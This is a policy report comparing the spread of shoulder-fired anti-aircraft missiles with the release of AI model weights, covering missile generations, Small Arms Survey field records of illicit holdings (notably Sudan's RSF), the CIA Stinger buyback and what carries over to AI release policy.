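# Portable missile proliferation and the control of released AI models

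## Portable missiles, model weights and the idea of comparing them

A man-portable air defence system, or MANPADS, is a short-range anti-aircraft missile that one person or a small crew can carry and fire. The United States and the Soviet Union fielded the first ones, the Redeye and the Strela, in the 1960s to give infantry some protection from aircraft. More than 20 states have since built about a million, according to the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance*. Some have reached rebels and terrorists through gifts from governments, the black market or theft from depots. Governments have tried to stop this by restricting exports, guarding stores, buying loose missiles and destroying surplus ones.

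AI developers face a problem that looks similar. An AI model's abilities are stored in a file, and once that file gets out, people the developer never chose can run it. Writers on AI policy often borrow ideas from arms control to address this problem. Whether those ideas work depends on how closely model files resemble portable missiles, feature by feature.

### What a portable missile consists of

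The common type has four parts. The missile comes sealed in a launch tube, which usually carries the sight as well. A gripstock, the detachable handle with the trigger, fits onto the tube, and in later models it also holds targeting electronics. A battery unit powers the missile before launch and in most models also cools its heat sensor with compressed gas. *MANPADS*, a survey for the German Foreign Office by Ashkenazi, Amuzu and colleagues, stresses that the weapon does not work if any of these parts is missing. The gripstock is reusable, but the battery unit runs for only 30 to 90 seconds once activated, and the gunner then has to replace it even if the missile has not left the tube. Recognition slides from the US Missile and Space Intelligence Center label the same four parts on the Soviet SA-7 and SA-14, the Western names for two Strela models.

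Most of these missiles steer by an infrared seeker, a sensor in the nose that picks up heat from the aircraft. When the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the seeker's field of view, a signal goes to the guidance section, which moves the fins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation* describes the flight as a series of these small corrections. The gunner has nothing more to do after launch, but flares and other hot objects can draw the missile away.

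Ashkenazi and colleagues sort the heat-seeking models into four generations by their seekers. First-generation missiles can only attack an aircraft from behind, and flares easily divert them. Second-generation missiles can attack from any direction. Third-generation seekers compare two bands of radiation and fourth-generation seekers form an image, which makes both much harder to decoy. "Advanced MANPADS" means these last two generations, which also have longer range than the first models. Published figures for the chance that one shot destroys its target run from 0.19 to 0.53 for the first generation and from 0.44 to 0.98 for the third. These figures come from different tests against different targets, so they are only a rough guide.

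Small arms are weapons that one person carries and uses, such as rifles and pistols. They are a separate and much larger class, but they matter here because governments have tried many of the same controls on them.

### What model weights are

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that set how a model weighs different aspects of its input. Training produces these numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that people can copy like any other.

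The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user and fix a flaw for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. The developer usually keeps the training code and data, so "open-weight" is not quite the same as "open source". The developer of an open-weight model loses those powers at release, which is when weights or code leave the developer's control. Leaks and thefts also count as release, though nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

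Developers also add safeguards, training or filtering intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove these safeguards. Keeping the best models closed delays the spread of their capabilities for a limited time, since advanced open-weight models trail them by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

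Autonomous weapon software lets a drone or other weapon navigate, find a target or strike it without continuous human control. Some of this software contains a trained model with its own weights, and some is ordinary code. A general chatbot is not weapon software, although it might help someone write such software or plan an attack.

### Where control can act

A weapon can pass through five stages: making, storing, transferring, using and recovering. Control is possible at each of them, but not equally.

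*Making* is the most visible stage for both technologies. Chris Hughes of the UK Ministry of Defence told a meeting in 2007 that no insurgent could assemble one of these missiles in a garage, and Ashkenazi and colleagues agree that home-made versions are very unlikely. For AI, training uses hardware on a scale that a government could watch. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it afterwards takes only a single cluster of a few chips.

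Locks, guards and inventory checks protect stored missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates its members' export controls, asks importers to store firing mechanisms and missiles separately and to take inventory every month. Protecting stored model weights requires computer security, which varies between companies and may not stop the best-resourced attackers.

At the *transfer* stage, a government can require an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign recipient. It can then carry out end-use monitoring, checking that the buyer still holds and guards what it bought. Both measures are meant to prevent diversion, the passing of a lawfully held weapon to a user its owner or exporter did not authorise. An open-weight download has no named buyer for an inspector to visit afterwards.

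A technical use control is a feature built into a weapon or model that limits who can use it, where, when or for what. In 2003, the G8 governments agreed to explore launch controls for portable missiles. Model safeguards are also technical use controls, with the difference that the user of a downloaded model can work on defeating them in private for as long as it takes.

Missiles and model weights differ most in *recovery*. A buyback, which pays holders to hand in weapons, can take missiles out of circulation, and a multinational team found and destroyed 5,000 of them in Libya after the civil war. A hosting site can delete its copy of published weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain. Barnett adds that even a developer who honestly deletes an unreleased model cannot prove it to anyone,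 because ordinary training leaves copies across many chips.

### Five properties compared

| Property | Portable missile | Model weights | Autonomous weapon software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Hundreds of dollars to over $100,000 on illicit markets | Almost nothing, once someone has paid for training | Almost nothing, once someone has written it |
| Traceability | Countable object | Poor | Poor, unless someone captures the weapon |
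| Decay | Slow, and one shot uses it up | None | None, though defences may adapt |
| Supporting parts | Gripstock and battery unit | AI chips, owned or rented | A drone or other weapon, with sensors and a computer |
| Skill needed | Little for the controls, much more to hit reliably | Little to run, more to turn into harm | Practice in the field |

**Cost of a copy.** Ashkenazi and colleagues give black-market prices from about $5,000 for an early Strela to $160,000 for a Stinger, the main American model, or a late Russian Igla. Prices can fall much lower after a state collapses. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the occupation authority in Iraq bought looted missiles for $500 each. Someone who sells a missile no longer has it, but someone who passes on a copy of a model's weights keeps the original. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which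 fits on a portable drive. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), quoting earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, notes that in some cases whoever gets the weights can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training cost.

**Traceability.** A monthly inventory can reveal theft because a stolen missile is missing from the shelf, whereas copying model weights leaves the original in place. Developers can hide identifying patterns in weights, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model descends from another, but making marks that survive later modification remains an open problem. The rules for tracing missiles are also incomplete. The international tracing agreement of 2005 covers launchers but not ammunition, and some classifications treat the gripstock as the weapon and the missile in its tube as ammunition, which would leave the missile outside the agreement.

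Missiles age slowly. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, said in 2004 that an estimated useful life of more than 20 years for some components might be conservative. Ashkenazi and colleagues likewise found that the weapons can function after decades, though they become less reliable as motors, igniters and batteries degrade. Model weights do not degrade, and running them does not use them up. A model can even improve after release, as other people retrain it and build tools around it. It falls behind newer models, but it can still do everything it could at release.

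The missile comparison looks most useful for supporting parts, the equipment that a missile or a model needs in order to work. During the Libyan revolution, looters took advanced Igla-S missiles that had come with vehicle-mounted launchers, but could not fire them from the shoulder because they had no gripstocks. The Small Arms Survey estimated in 2004 that manufacturers had produced around 500,000 missiles but fewer than 100,000 complete systems. Model weights similarly need AI chips to run, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that possession of weights is "necessary but not sufficient". Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. Most people would use a model of that size through a cloud provider, which can check identities and keep logs.

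But a gripstock has one purpose and few legitimate owners, while chips have thousands of uses and anyone with a credit card can rent them. People also shrink models to fit the hardware they have. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools that run compressed models on consumer machines. So the need for hardware restricts who can run the largest models but does little to restrict who can run small ones.

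A German military expert told Ashkenazi and colleagues that half an hour of instruction would cover the basic operation of a Stinger. The Small Arms Survey held that hitting an aircraft takes training most people cannot get, and that the spread of know-how matters as much as the spread of the weapon. Both can be true, because working the controls is much easier than hitting a target under real conditions. A language model takes less skill to run than a missile, and unlike a missile, it can supply some of the knowledge its user lacks. It cannot supply the materials, the practice or the physical work.

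### Three positions on the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the arms control methods states use against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can be adapted to AI. It proposes keeping AI chips with legitimate users, guarding weights and research secrets, and building safeguards into the models.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also think the record is worth learning from, but they acknowledge differences. Private companies build AI, the product is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Verification is also harder. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable instrument exists for detecting a model's dangerous abilities.

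The nuclear cases concern states that sign treaties, which rebel groups don't do. That is a good reason to study portable missiles, which around 100 states own and which armed groups have obtained despite the rules. The nuclear record provides much less evidence about what happens after a weapon leaves state control.

Gomes doubts that limits on distribution work as well for files as for weapons. Gomes argues that Wassenaar-style rules are reasonably effective for goods that officials can see and trace, but less so for software that anyone can copy. The attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed, and Gomes writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Barnett is just as pessimistic about controlling weights after release. Both would control hardware instead, but for opposite purposes. Barnett wants chips gathered in monitored data centres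 to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Gomes wants weights to circulate and the checks to be placed on chips, under an international body modelled loosely on the nuclear inspectorate, so that physical control would apply to the chips rather than the files.

Gomes also argues that restriction, if used alone, pushes demand into smuggling, offshore services and unsupervised local use. But Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks, especially where a model's capabilities are extreme. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course of tiered release, in which openness depends on demonstrated safety and context.

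Much of this disagreement comes down to how much delay an imperfect control buys, and whom it delays.

### Lone attackers, insurgents and state-backed militias

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting as part of a government. The term covers both a person working alone and a militia with an army's equipment, and evidence about one can be almost useless for understanding the other.

Lone attackers hardly appear in the missile record. Ashkenazi and colleagues identified about fifty attacks on civilian aircraft, almost all in active war zones, with only two documented cases elsewhere. It is hard to tell whether controls stopped individuals or few ever tried. Lone attackers are, however, a central worry in the AI debate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI help with planning gives one person adaptable guidance without the exposure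 that comes with accomplices. They judge that it will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while physical obstacles still limit the damage. Deleted downloads, intact safeguards and expensive hardware should all matter most against lone attackers, because they have no organisation to help them.

Insurgents have people, territory and time to practise. They can loot a depot, buy missing parts and learn from failed shots. Kempkey and colleagues distinguish between downloading a technology and acquiring it in a war zone, where people also learn to use it under fire, get round countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics. Their example is Mexican cartels, which are criminal groups rather than insurgents. Cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and the transfer from conflict zones so far has been of human skill, not AI knowledge. Keeping model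 weights closed would remove one of several inputs for groups like these.

State-backed militias can get everything they need from a patron. The United States gave Stingers to Afghan fighters in the 1980s, and export rules could not have stopped a government that wanted to supply them. A patron could provide chips, technicians and access to a closed model in the same way, so controls on public release matter least for these militias. The patron's own restraint matters most, and it also affects others because what a patron supplies can spread beyond the militia. Many of the Afghan Stingers remained unaccounted for after the war, and the Arms Control Association reports that some ended up on the black market and with terrorists.

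## Field records of missiles held by armed groups

Armed groups do not publish inventories, but many post pictures of their missiles. The Small Arms Survey collects these pictures and others from the field in its Database of Illicit MANPADS, which starts in 2011. Matt Schroeder, a senior researcher there, has written three studies based on it: *The Illicit Possession and Transfer of MANPADS* (2022), which covers the whole world; *Persistent Perils* (2024), on the Middle East and North Africa; and *Arsenal Upgrades* (2026), on one armed group in Sudan.

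### How the database works

The Survey calls a missile illicit when holding, moving or using it breaches national or international law, or when the legality is in dispute. Its researchers gather imagery from journalists, social media, declassified government files and reports by UN panels of experts, the small teams that investigate breaches of sanctions. They identify the model from the missile's shape. An Igla-1, for instance, has a nose made of three cones, visible once the launch tube's cap is off. Markings on the tube or gripstock often show the year of manufacture, factory and lot number.

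A correct identification can change what a sighting means. In October 2023 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, posted a video that showed a government plane coming down and then a fighter with a launch tube in a clear plastic bag. The UN panel on Sudan thought the tube was probably an SA-7, a 1960s design common in the region. Schroeder identified it from a photograph as an FN-16, a recent Chinese model that nobody had documented outside government control.

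Cases fall into two categories according to where the picture came from. For category I, the picture must come from a source the Survey trusts: a government body, a UN panel, a journalist or researcher who was in the area, or an armed group with an established habit of posting pictures of its own weapons. A case from another source can also enter category I if the Survey corroborates the key facts. Category II covers cases where the source of the picture is unknown or not on the trusted list. The Survey excludes reports that have no picture or whose imagery looks false or manipulated.

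A separate code records whether the picture shows a complete weapon. Nearly half the cases in the 2024 study involve incomplete weapons, and in Niger and Tunisia the Survey found only incomplete ones. Of the 47 coded entries in the study's table of advanced missiles, only six are both category I and clearly complete, so only those six offer a trusted picture of a whole, ready-to-fire weapon. The other entries are not all weak evidence, because they often show the tube, gripstock and battery unit, with a cap hiding whether there is a missile inside.

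Because the database requires pictures, it is less likely to include false reports, but it overrepresents groups that parade their missiles every year and may never include groups that hide them.

### The counts

The global study found 406 reports of illicit possession and transfer in 32 countries and territories between 2011 and 2021. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for nearly three-quarters of the activity. In that region, Schroeder counted 237 reports from January 2015 to August 2023, involving at least 12 models in 13 of its 26 states and territories. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some reports twice. Each report records a sighting, which may be of one battery unit or a dozen missiles.

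Most of the missiles the Survey finds are old. Strela-2-type missiles (the SA-7 and its many copies) appeared in all 13 affected states and were the only type found in four. Worldwide, they appeared in 23 of the 32 countries and were the only type in 12, according to TWZ's *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing*, a detailed account of the 2022 study. The dates the Survey could read on Strela-2M launch tubes ranged from 1971 to 1987. Groups in Gaza and Iraq filmed launches between 2020 and 2023, so some of these missiles still fly.

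Advanced MANPADS are nearly as widespread in the region. Armed groups or other unauthorised holders had them in nine states, with more than one model in at least seven of those.

Missiles have continued to escape government control since governments tightened their rules in the 2000s, even though nearly every government has endorsed those rules in some form. Schroeder checked which models had ever appeared outside government control before 2011. At least five of the seven advanced models now documented in the region had not, and the global study likewise found at least five new ones out of nine.

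### Where the advanced missiles come from

Schroeder distinguishes three sources of armed groups' missiles: governments that arm proxy groups, looted government stocks, and armed groups that pass missiles to each other or capture them.

Government transfers have the longest history. The Libyan ruler Muammar Qaddafi supplied the Strela-2s used in the first documented plots to shoot down airliners, in the early 1970s, when the model had only recently entered service. Afghan fighters could not have obtained new Stingers in the 1980s without American help. Both models were too new and scarce at the time to be available on the black market, as were most of the advanced missiles documented since 2015.

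Rebels in Syria received several dozen Chinese FN-6 missiles in this way around 2012. Officials and rebels told the *New York Times* that Qatar had bought the missiles from Sudan and moved them through Türkiye. Sudan denied this, but the production dates on the tubes and gripstocks fit the account, as does the presence of other recent Sudanese munitions in rebel stores. Some of the missiles then travelled further. The Islamic State shot down an Iraqi military helicopter with an FN-6 in 2014, and in 2016 the Lebanese army seized a complete FN-6 from an arms dealer with alleged links to an al-Qaeda affiliate. Schroeder thinks the seized missile most likely came from Syria too, since Lebanon had no known source of its own. The covert delivery to Syrian rebels thus probably armed two other groups that the suppliers may never have wanted to arm.

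The evidence that Iran supplied armed groups is more detailed. Four groups have QW-1 or QW-18 missiles, which are also Chinese designs: Hamas, Lebanese Hezbollah, the Iraqi militia Kata'ib Hezbollah and the Houthi movement in Yemen. All four receive Iranian military support. Iran is the only government besides China that Schroeder knows to hold both models, which it assembles as the Misagh-1 and Misagh-2. In January 2013, Yemeni authorities stopped a ship called the *Jihan* on its way from Iran and found, among other weapons, ten QW-series missiles with five gripstocks and twenty battery units. Five years later, Hamas fighters paraded in Gaza with QW-18 gripstocks. Two of these came from the same lot as one found on the ship, and their serial numbers differed from its number by nine and ten.

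Evidence of this kind is rarely stronger, but investigators still disagreed about how much it proved. Five members of the UN panel that examined the *Jihan* shipment concluded that it violated the sanctions on Iran, while three concluded only that a violation was probable.

Armed groups can loot missiles only when a government loses control of a depot, as happened in Iraq, Libya and Syria. Sudan is the most recent case, and all three sources may have contributed missiles there.

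### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Before 2023, armed groups in Sudan seem to have held only a few missiles, most of them old. In May 2023, a month after the civil war began, RSF fighters posed with several FN-6s outside the Republican Palace in Khartoum. By January 2026, the Survey had identified eight missile models held by the RSF, five of them advanced.

| Model | Generation | Design | Years seen | Complete weapon seen |
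|---|---|---|---|---|
| HN-5 | First | Chinese | 2023 | Yes |
| Strela-2 type | First | Soviet, maker unclear | 2023–26 | Yes |
| Igla-1 | Second | Soviet/Russian | 2025 | No |
| Igla | Third | Soviet/Russian | 2023 | Yes |
| Igla-S | Third | Soviet/Russian | 2023, 2025 | No |
| QW type | Third | Chinese | 2025 | No |
| FN-6 type | Third or fourth | Chinese | 2023–25 | Yes |
| FN-16 | Third or fourth | Chinese | 2023–25 | Yes |

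No other armed group in the region has shown as many missiles as the RSF, and Hezbollah is the only other group with more than four. The RSF wanted the missiles because the army it is fighting has jets, helicopters and drones. The Small Arms Survey presents the case as a change in the problem, because governments designed their controls with terrorists in mind and the missiles are now going to forces that fight much like armies.

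The number of models gives little idea of the number of missiles. It is consistent with a force that takes what it can get from several sources, which have proved difficult to trace. The RSF overran army bases, and in July 2023 it filmed a cave-like store in Khartoum with hundreds of crates of munitions. Among them were an FN-6 tube and several Strela-type tubes under a layer of dust, with no gripstocks or batteries visible. These are the only RSF missiles that Schroeder could trace to government stocks with confidence. The Igla-1 in the table also came from the army, if the RSF's account of seizing it in late 2025 is right.

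Other armed groups may have contributed a few missiles. Rebels in Darfur had received some Iglas years earlier from the Sudan People's Liberation Army, the southern rebel force that later became South Sudan's army. UN investigators found that these missiles were of little use to the Darfur rebels because nobody had trained the rebels to use them.

According to several accounts, missiles reached Sudan from abroad. The UN panel judged it credible that the United Arab Emirates had sent the RSF weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, through Chad. The Emirates have repeatedly denied this. American officials spoke of reports that the Russian mercenary group Wagner had moved missiles into Sudan through the Central African Republic. CNN reported an airdrop from Libya, which Wagner's leader denied. Schroeder sees no reason to doubt these claims but cannot confirm them, because none came with shipping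 papers or pictures of the missiles or their crates.

The FN-16 is the best clue to how the RSF got its missiles. As of August 2023, the defence publisher Jane's knew of only three countries that had imported it: Cambodia, Cameroon and Pakistan. No armed group had ever shown one. A missile that rare is unlikely to have come through a dealer, so Schroeder concludes that a state or its agent very probably supplied it or helped the RSF to get it, though nobody has established which state.

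### More Chinese designs, hardly any Western ones

The increase in Chinese models is one of the clearest changes in the data. *Proliferation of MANPADS* (Hunter, September 2001) put the number of guerrilla and terrorist groups with portable missiles at up to 27, only three of which had Chinese models. From 2015 to mid-2023, the Survey found Chinese designs with at least 14 groups in the Middle East and North Africa alone, 12 of which had advanced models. Chinese designs have now overtaken the Igla family as the advanced missiles researchers most often find outside government control in the region.

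Some of the growth may only reflect better evidence. Hunter wrote before fighters carried camera phones, and the Survey would have missed many of its cases if the missiles' owners had not posted pictures of them online. But better evidence does not easily explain the change in the mix of missiles, because it should also have revealed more Russian ones.

Most of the Chinese-designed missiles came directly or indirectly from countries that had imported them, so "Chinese-designed" also does not mean that China supplied the group. Schroeder still blames China for weak checks on what its customers do with the missiles and for selling to Iran over many years while Iran was arming militias.

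From 2015 to August 2023, the Survey found no Western missiles outside government control in the region. Schroeder takes this as a sign that Western export controls and storage practices are still sound. They may well be, but the absence could also be because the arsenals looted in Iraq and Libya held mostly Soviet-designed missiles. Even so, deciding not to sell missiles to a fragile government is itself a form of export control, and it requires no later inspections.

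Global records are a little more mixed. TWZ lists small numbers of American, British, Polish and Pakistani systems found in Afghanistan, Libya, Mexico and Ukraine. The Mexican find was one old American Redeye launcher, possibly without a missile. The regional study also ends too early to show what will become of the missiles Western governments have sent to Ukraine, which already included more than 1,400 American Stingers by 2022.

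Hunter attributes the loss of the Afghan Stingers partly to poor bookkeeping at the CIA, which had delivered over 1,000 of them. Stingers still work in much the same way. The main change since then is whom the United States is willing to give them to, and on what terms.

### Two reports from 2026

Irish and Saul reported in *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say* (Reuters, 30 July 2026) that Iran was about to receive the first of 300 to 400 Chinese systems, including QW-12s and FN-16s. Three unnamed sources put the price at $60–70 million and said a Hong Kong company was acting as intermediary. Iran was rebuilding its air defences during a war with the United States and Israel. China's foreign ministry called the reports "completely groundless".

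A possible sequel came three months later. Militarnyi's *Baghdad Suspects Israel of Striking Warehouses Storing Air Defense Systems* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper *Asharq al-Awsat*, whose sources in Iraq said that air raids in October had hit two weapons depots there. They said the raids destroyed a large shipment of Chinese air defence systems that had just arrived from Iran and had already gone to an Iranian-backed militia. Iraqi officials suspected Israel. Nobody has independently confirmed who struck the depots or what was in them.

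Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and the Survey would not add either to its database without pictures of the missiles. If the reports are right, the supply route is the one the *Jihan* evidence pointed to in 2013, with China selling missiles to Iran and Iran passing some of them on. The sale would also make future tracing harder. The argument that a state supplied the RSF's FN-16s depends on how few countries had any, and it still holds for those missiles because they appeared in 2023. Once Iran had hundreds, investigators could infer less from finding an FN-16 with a militia.

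### What a photograph leaves out

Nobody knows how many missiles armed groups hold. In May 2023 the military wing of Palestinian Islamic Jihad displayed eight at one ceremony, including four Iglas. It had never shown more than two Iglas before. The group may have acquired more, or it may have had them all along. Hamas has not shown a complete advanced missile, but Schroeder says it may be deliberately hiding newer ones.

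It is nearly as hard to tell from a picture whether a missile works. A Syrian commander told the *New York Times* that most of the FN-6s his men received did not work and that some had exploded, killing or wounding six of the men, yet those same missiles look formidable in photographs. Film of a launch is better evidence, but groups presumably post the launches that went well. It is also unclear whether the weapons in the Gaza parade can fire, because they combined QW-18 gripstocks with Strela-type tubes, a pairing nobody had seen before.

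Photographs seldom show who supplied a missile to the group that now has it. Markings identify the factory and year of manufacture, but not how many owners the missile has had since, and some groups paint over them. North Korean HT-16 missiles have appeared with Syrian rebels and with Hamas. The Syrian rebels seem to have taken theirs from government stocks, but Hamas might have got its missiles from North Korea, either directly or through Iran. The North Korean government is unlikely to help trace them by serial number.

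The counts miss hidden missiles, but they also include broken or incomplete ones, which make the danger look greater than it is. The Survey's figures are most reliable on which models have escaped government control and in which countries, and least reliable as a measure of firepower.

### Eighteen years without a successful attack on an airliner

Armed groups have been acquiring better missiles, but successful attacks on civilian aircraft have stopped. In *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND Corporation study for the US State Department, Zeigler, Hou and colleagues count more than 60 civilian aircraft hit since 1975, with more than 1,000 deaths. Their count starts with an Air Vietnam airliner that crashed in March 1975, killing 26 people, but the Arms Control Association dates the first successful attack to 1978, when guerrillas brought down an Air Rhodesia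 flight. When Zeigler and colleagues wrote, nobody had attempted an attack on a civilian aircraft since 2007. In June 2026, Schroeder reported that there had been no successful attack for 18 years.

Sixty hits between 1975 and 2007 is nearly two a year, so 18 years without one is very unlikely to be luck. The international campaign to control the missiles began after two attacks. In 2002 attackers fired at an Israeli airliner near Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. A year later a missile hit a DHL cargo plane as it left Baghdad. Governments then destroyed tens of thousands of surplus missiles, secured depots that held thousands more, and agreed on export guidelines. Schroeder says the steep fall in attacks "coincided with" this work, but does not say the work caused it.

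The timing of the attacks suggests that the controls do not explain all of the decline. Most of the attacks happened in the 1980s and 1990s, before the campaign existed. Zeigler and colleagues found that 64 percent took place in Africa, two-thirds of those in southern Africa, and that the attacks occurred overwhelmingly in civil wars. In 37 percent of cases, a foreign state had troops fighting on one side. They suggest that rivalry during and just after the Cold War drove the attacks. The largest cluster of attacks would therefore have ended with the wars in southern Africa, even without the controls.

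Scarcity does not explain it either. In 2001 Hunter put the number of armed groups with missiles at 27. In 2019 Zeigler and colleagues counted 57 that certainly or possibly had them. The two studies used different methods, but if controls had worked by keeping missiles away from armed groups in general, the number should not have doubled.

These groups can also still hit aircraft. The Islamic State brought down a helicopter in Iraq in 2014, and Kurdish fighters of the PKK appear to have shot down a Turkish attack helicopter with an Igla in 2016. An airliner is an easier target than either helicopter because it is large, undefended and slow to turn. In the DHL attack, the gunmen fired two missiles, and the older, cruder one hit. So the groups that own missiles today could probably hit an airliner if one came within range. They may not want to, their patrons may forbid it, or airlines may have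 learned to avoid the places where they fight. None of these studies can separate those explanations. Zeigler and colleagues warn that some of the most capable groups have shown little concern for civilian lives.

The controls have probably made the most difference to groups that don't appear in the data. Outside the Middle East and North Africa, armed groups rarely get advanced missiles unless they have a sponsor or overrun a depot. Even well-funded drug cartels have mostly failed to get them. The campaign was meant to prevent attacks like the one in Mombasa, on a tourist flight far from any front line, and nobody has carried out another since. The controls seem to deserve part of the credit for that. The low number of attacks over war zones seems to depend more on which wars are being fought and what the fighters want to shoot at. Schroeder does not expect the number to stay low if advanced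 missiles keep spreading.

### What carries over to AI

In these studies, the decisive step is nearly always a government sending missiles to a proxy, selling them to a customer that would pass them on, or failing to guard a depot. Trade between groups is decisive far less often. Schroeder finds that this trade reaches few new holders, most of them in the same region as the first ones.

An AI developer that publishes its weights, or fails to guard them, is in the position of the government that supplies the missiles. The missile record is a good reason to concentrate on how developers release and guard weights, and on anyone else who holds a copy with permission, such as a partner company or a government. In Sudan, Qatar and Iran, the trouble was with the second holder. A developer that shares closed weights with a customer runs the same risk, however good its own security is.

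The limited trade in missiles between armed groups has no parallel for AI models, because whoever passes on a file also keeps it. Qatar's reported shipment put several dozen missiles into one war, whereas a published model is available everywhere on the same day. The first supplier's choice therefore matters even more for models than for missiles, and a single permissive supplier undermines everyone else's policy much more. The clean record of Western missiles in the region had some value even while China and Iran were less careful, because a Stinger that stays in its depot is one missile fewer in the war, but a developer that withholds its weights gains very little if another publishes an equally capable model.

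Researchers could follow the FN-6 missile across four countries because fighters posed for photographs with it and the factory had stencilled a date on it. Someone who runs a downloaded model in private leaves no such picture, so a comparable database of who holds which weights would miss most holders.

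## Buyback and destruction programmes for missiles and guns

The CIA gave Stingers to Afghan rebels in the late 1980s and spent much of the next decade trying to buy them back. This buyback is the best-known attempt to recover portable missiles from armed groups, but the official accounts were still secret when Schroeder reviewed the programme in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* in 2007. The published figures come from journalists, former officials and middlemen, and they differ widely.

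### How the CIA lost track of the Stingers

Even the number of missiles supplied is uncertain by a factor of two. Slate reported in 2001 that the CIA shipped 300 in 1986 and 700 in 1987. Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* gives a total of 2,000 to 2,500, and the difference may be because Slate's count stops in 1987. Kunkle's *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (2023) puts the agreed supply at 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year, with 250 gripstocks, so two years of deliveries would roughly reach Coll's total.

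The CIA logged the missiles' serial numbers and knew fairly well what it had shipped. But the shipments went to Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), which chose which Afghan commanders got the missiles. Pakistan also refused to let Americans into the region to oversee training, so Pakistani officers learned to use the weapon in the United States and came home to teach the Afghans. Because the CIA wanted to be able to deny its role, it kept its own people away from the front. Coll writes that the missiles were "beyond auditing" once they were in Afghanistan.

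ISI favoured some commanders over others. It distrusted Ahmed Shah Massoud, one of the most effective commanders of the war, while many of the Stingers went to commanders associated with anti-American Islamist leaders. Massoud told a CIA officer in 1996 that he had received only eight, at the very end of the war, and the CIA confirmed this.

Some missiles were captured or diverted even earlier. Soviet special forces captured four in an ambush in 1987. According to Kunkle, Iran took sixteen from a party that had wandered across the border, while Slate reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards took several dozen in an ambush. Pakistan kept some, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that it had passed Stingers to China, which Pakistan denied. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director who started the arms pipeline to Afghanistan, said in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's Leaking Pipeline*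 that it would be no surprise if only 20 percent of the weapons of all kinds got through.

Many Stingers that did arrive went unused. ISI counted 187 firings up to August 1987, less than a fifth of one year's supply. Commanders were saving missiles for the war they expected against the Kabul government after the Soviets left, and owning a Stinger had become a mark of status.

### Buying them back

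Schroeder dates the start of the buyback, Operation Missing in Action Stinger, to 1990. In 1993 the CIA asked for a further $55 million. By March 1994 Congress had authorised more than $65 million over three years, according to a *Washington Post* report carried in the Roanoke Times as *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994). That was about twice what 1,000 Stingers had cost new. ISI, which had distributed the missiles and kept some, handled most of the purchases and earned an authorised commission on each one.

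The CIA had to raise its offer over time. A source involved in the deals told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the price was $65,000 in the early 1990s, commission included, and $120,000 after the September 11 attacks. Other reports put the CIA's offer at $68,000 in late 1993, at $80,000 to $150,000 in the mid-1990s, and possibly as high as $200,000.

Slate reported that the CIA's offers drove up the black-market price of Stingers, which is plausible, but the CIA was not always the highest bidder. Dealers in a Pakistani border town told the Christian Science Monitor, for its January 1992 article *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*, that Stingers had sold for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s. In November 1993 the Sioux City Journal cited Pakistani press reports of prices above $200,000, three times the CIA's offer, so the CIA was probably not setting the price.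 Iran was also bidding. Time's *Reaping What We Sowed* reported that it had sent two delegations to Kabul with generous offers.

Nobody has published a count of the missiles bought back, but other figures limit the possible range. At $80,000 to $150,000 each, $65 million would buy roughly 430 to 810 missiles, not counting commissions. According to Coll, the CIA thought about 600 were still missing in 1996, and Kunkle gives 300 to 600 for the late 1990s. If the CIA had supplied only 1,000, with 600 missing and 187 fired by August 1987, about 200 would be left to account for all later firings, captures and purchases. If it supplied more than 2,000, several hundred could have been bought back.

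The larger number looks more likely, because it comes from the same CIA estimates as the figure of 600 missing missiles, and because Coll says commanders were willing to sell. A former intelligence officer still called the programme an abysmal failure in Slate's report. Both could be right, since the CIA may have bought several hundred Stingers and left several hundred more in circulation, enough to supply terrorists who wanted them.

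Schroeder says the missing missiles had scattered among many groups, and the rebels still needed them against the Afghan government's air force. Coll says aircraft mattered little in the civil war of the mid-1990s, which was one reason commanders were willing to sell. Both accounts can be right if the need for the missiles fell after 1992, when the rebels overthrew the government the Soviets had left behind.

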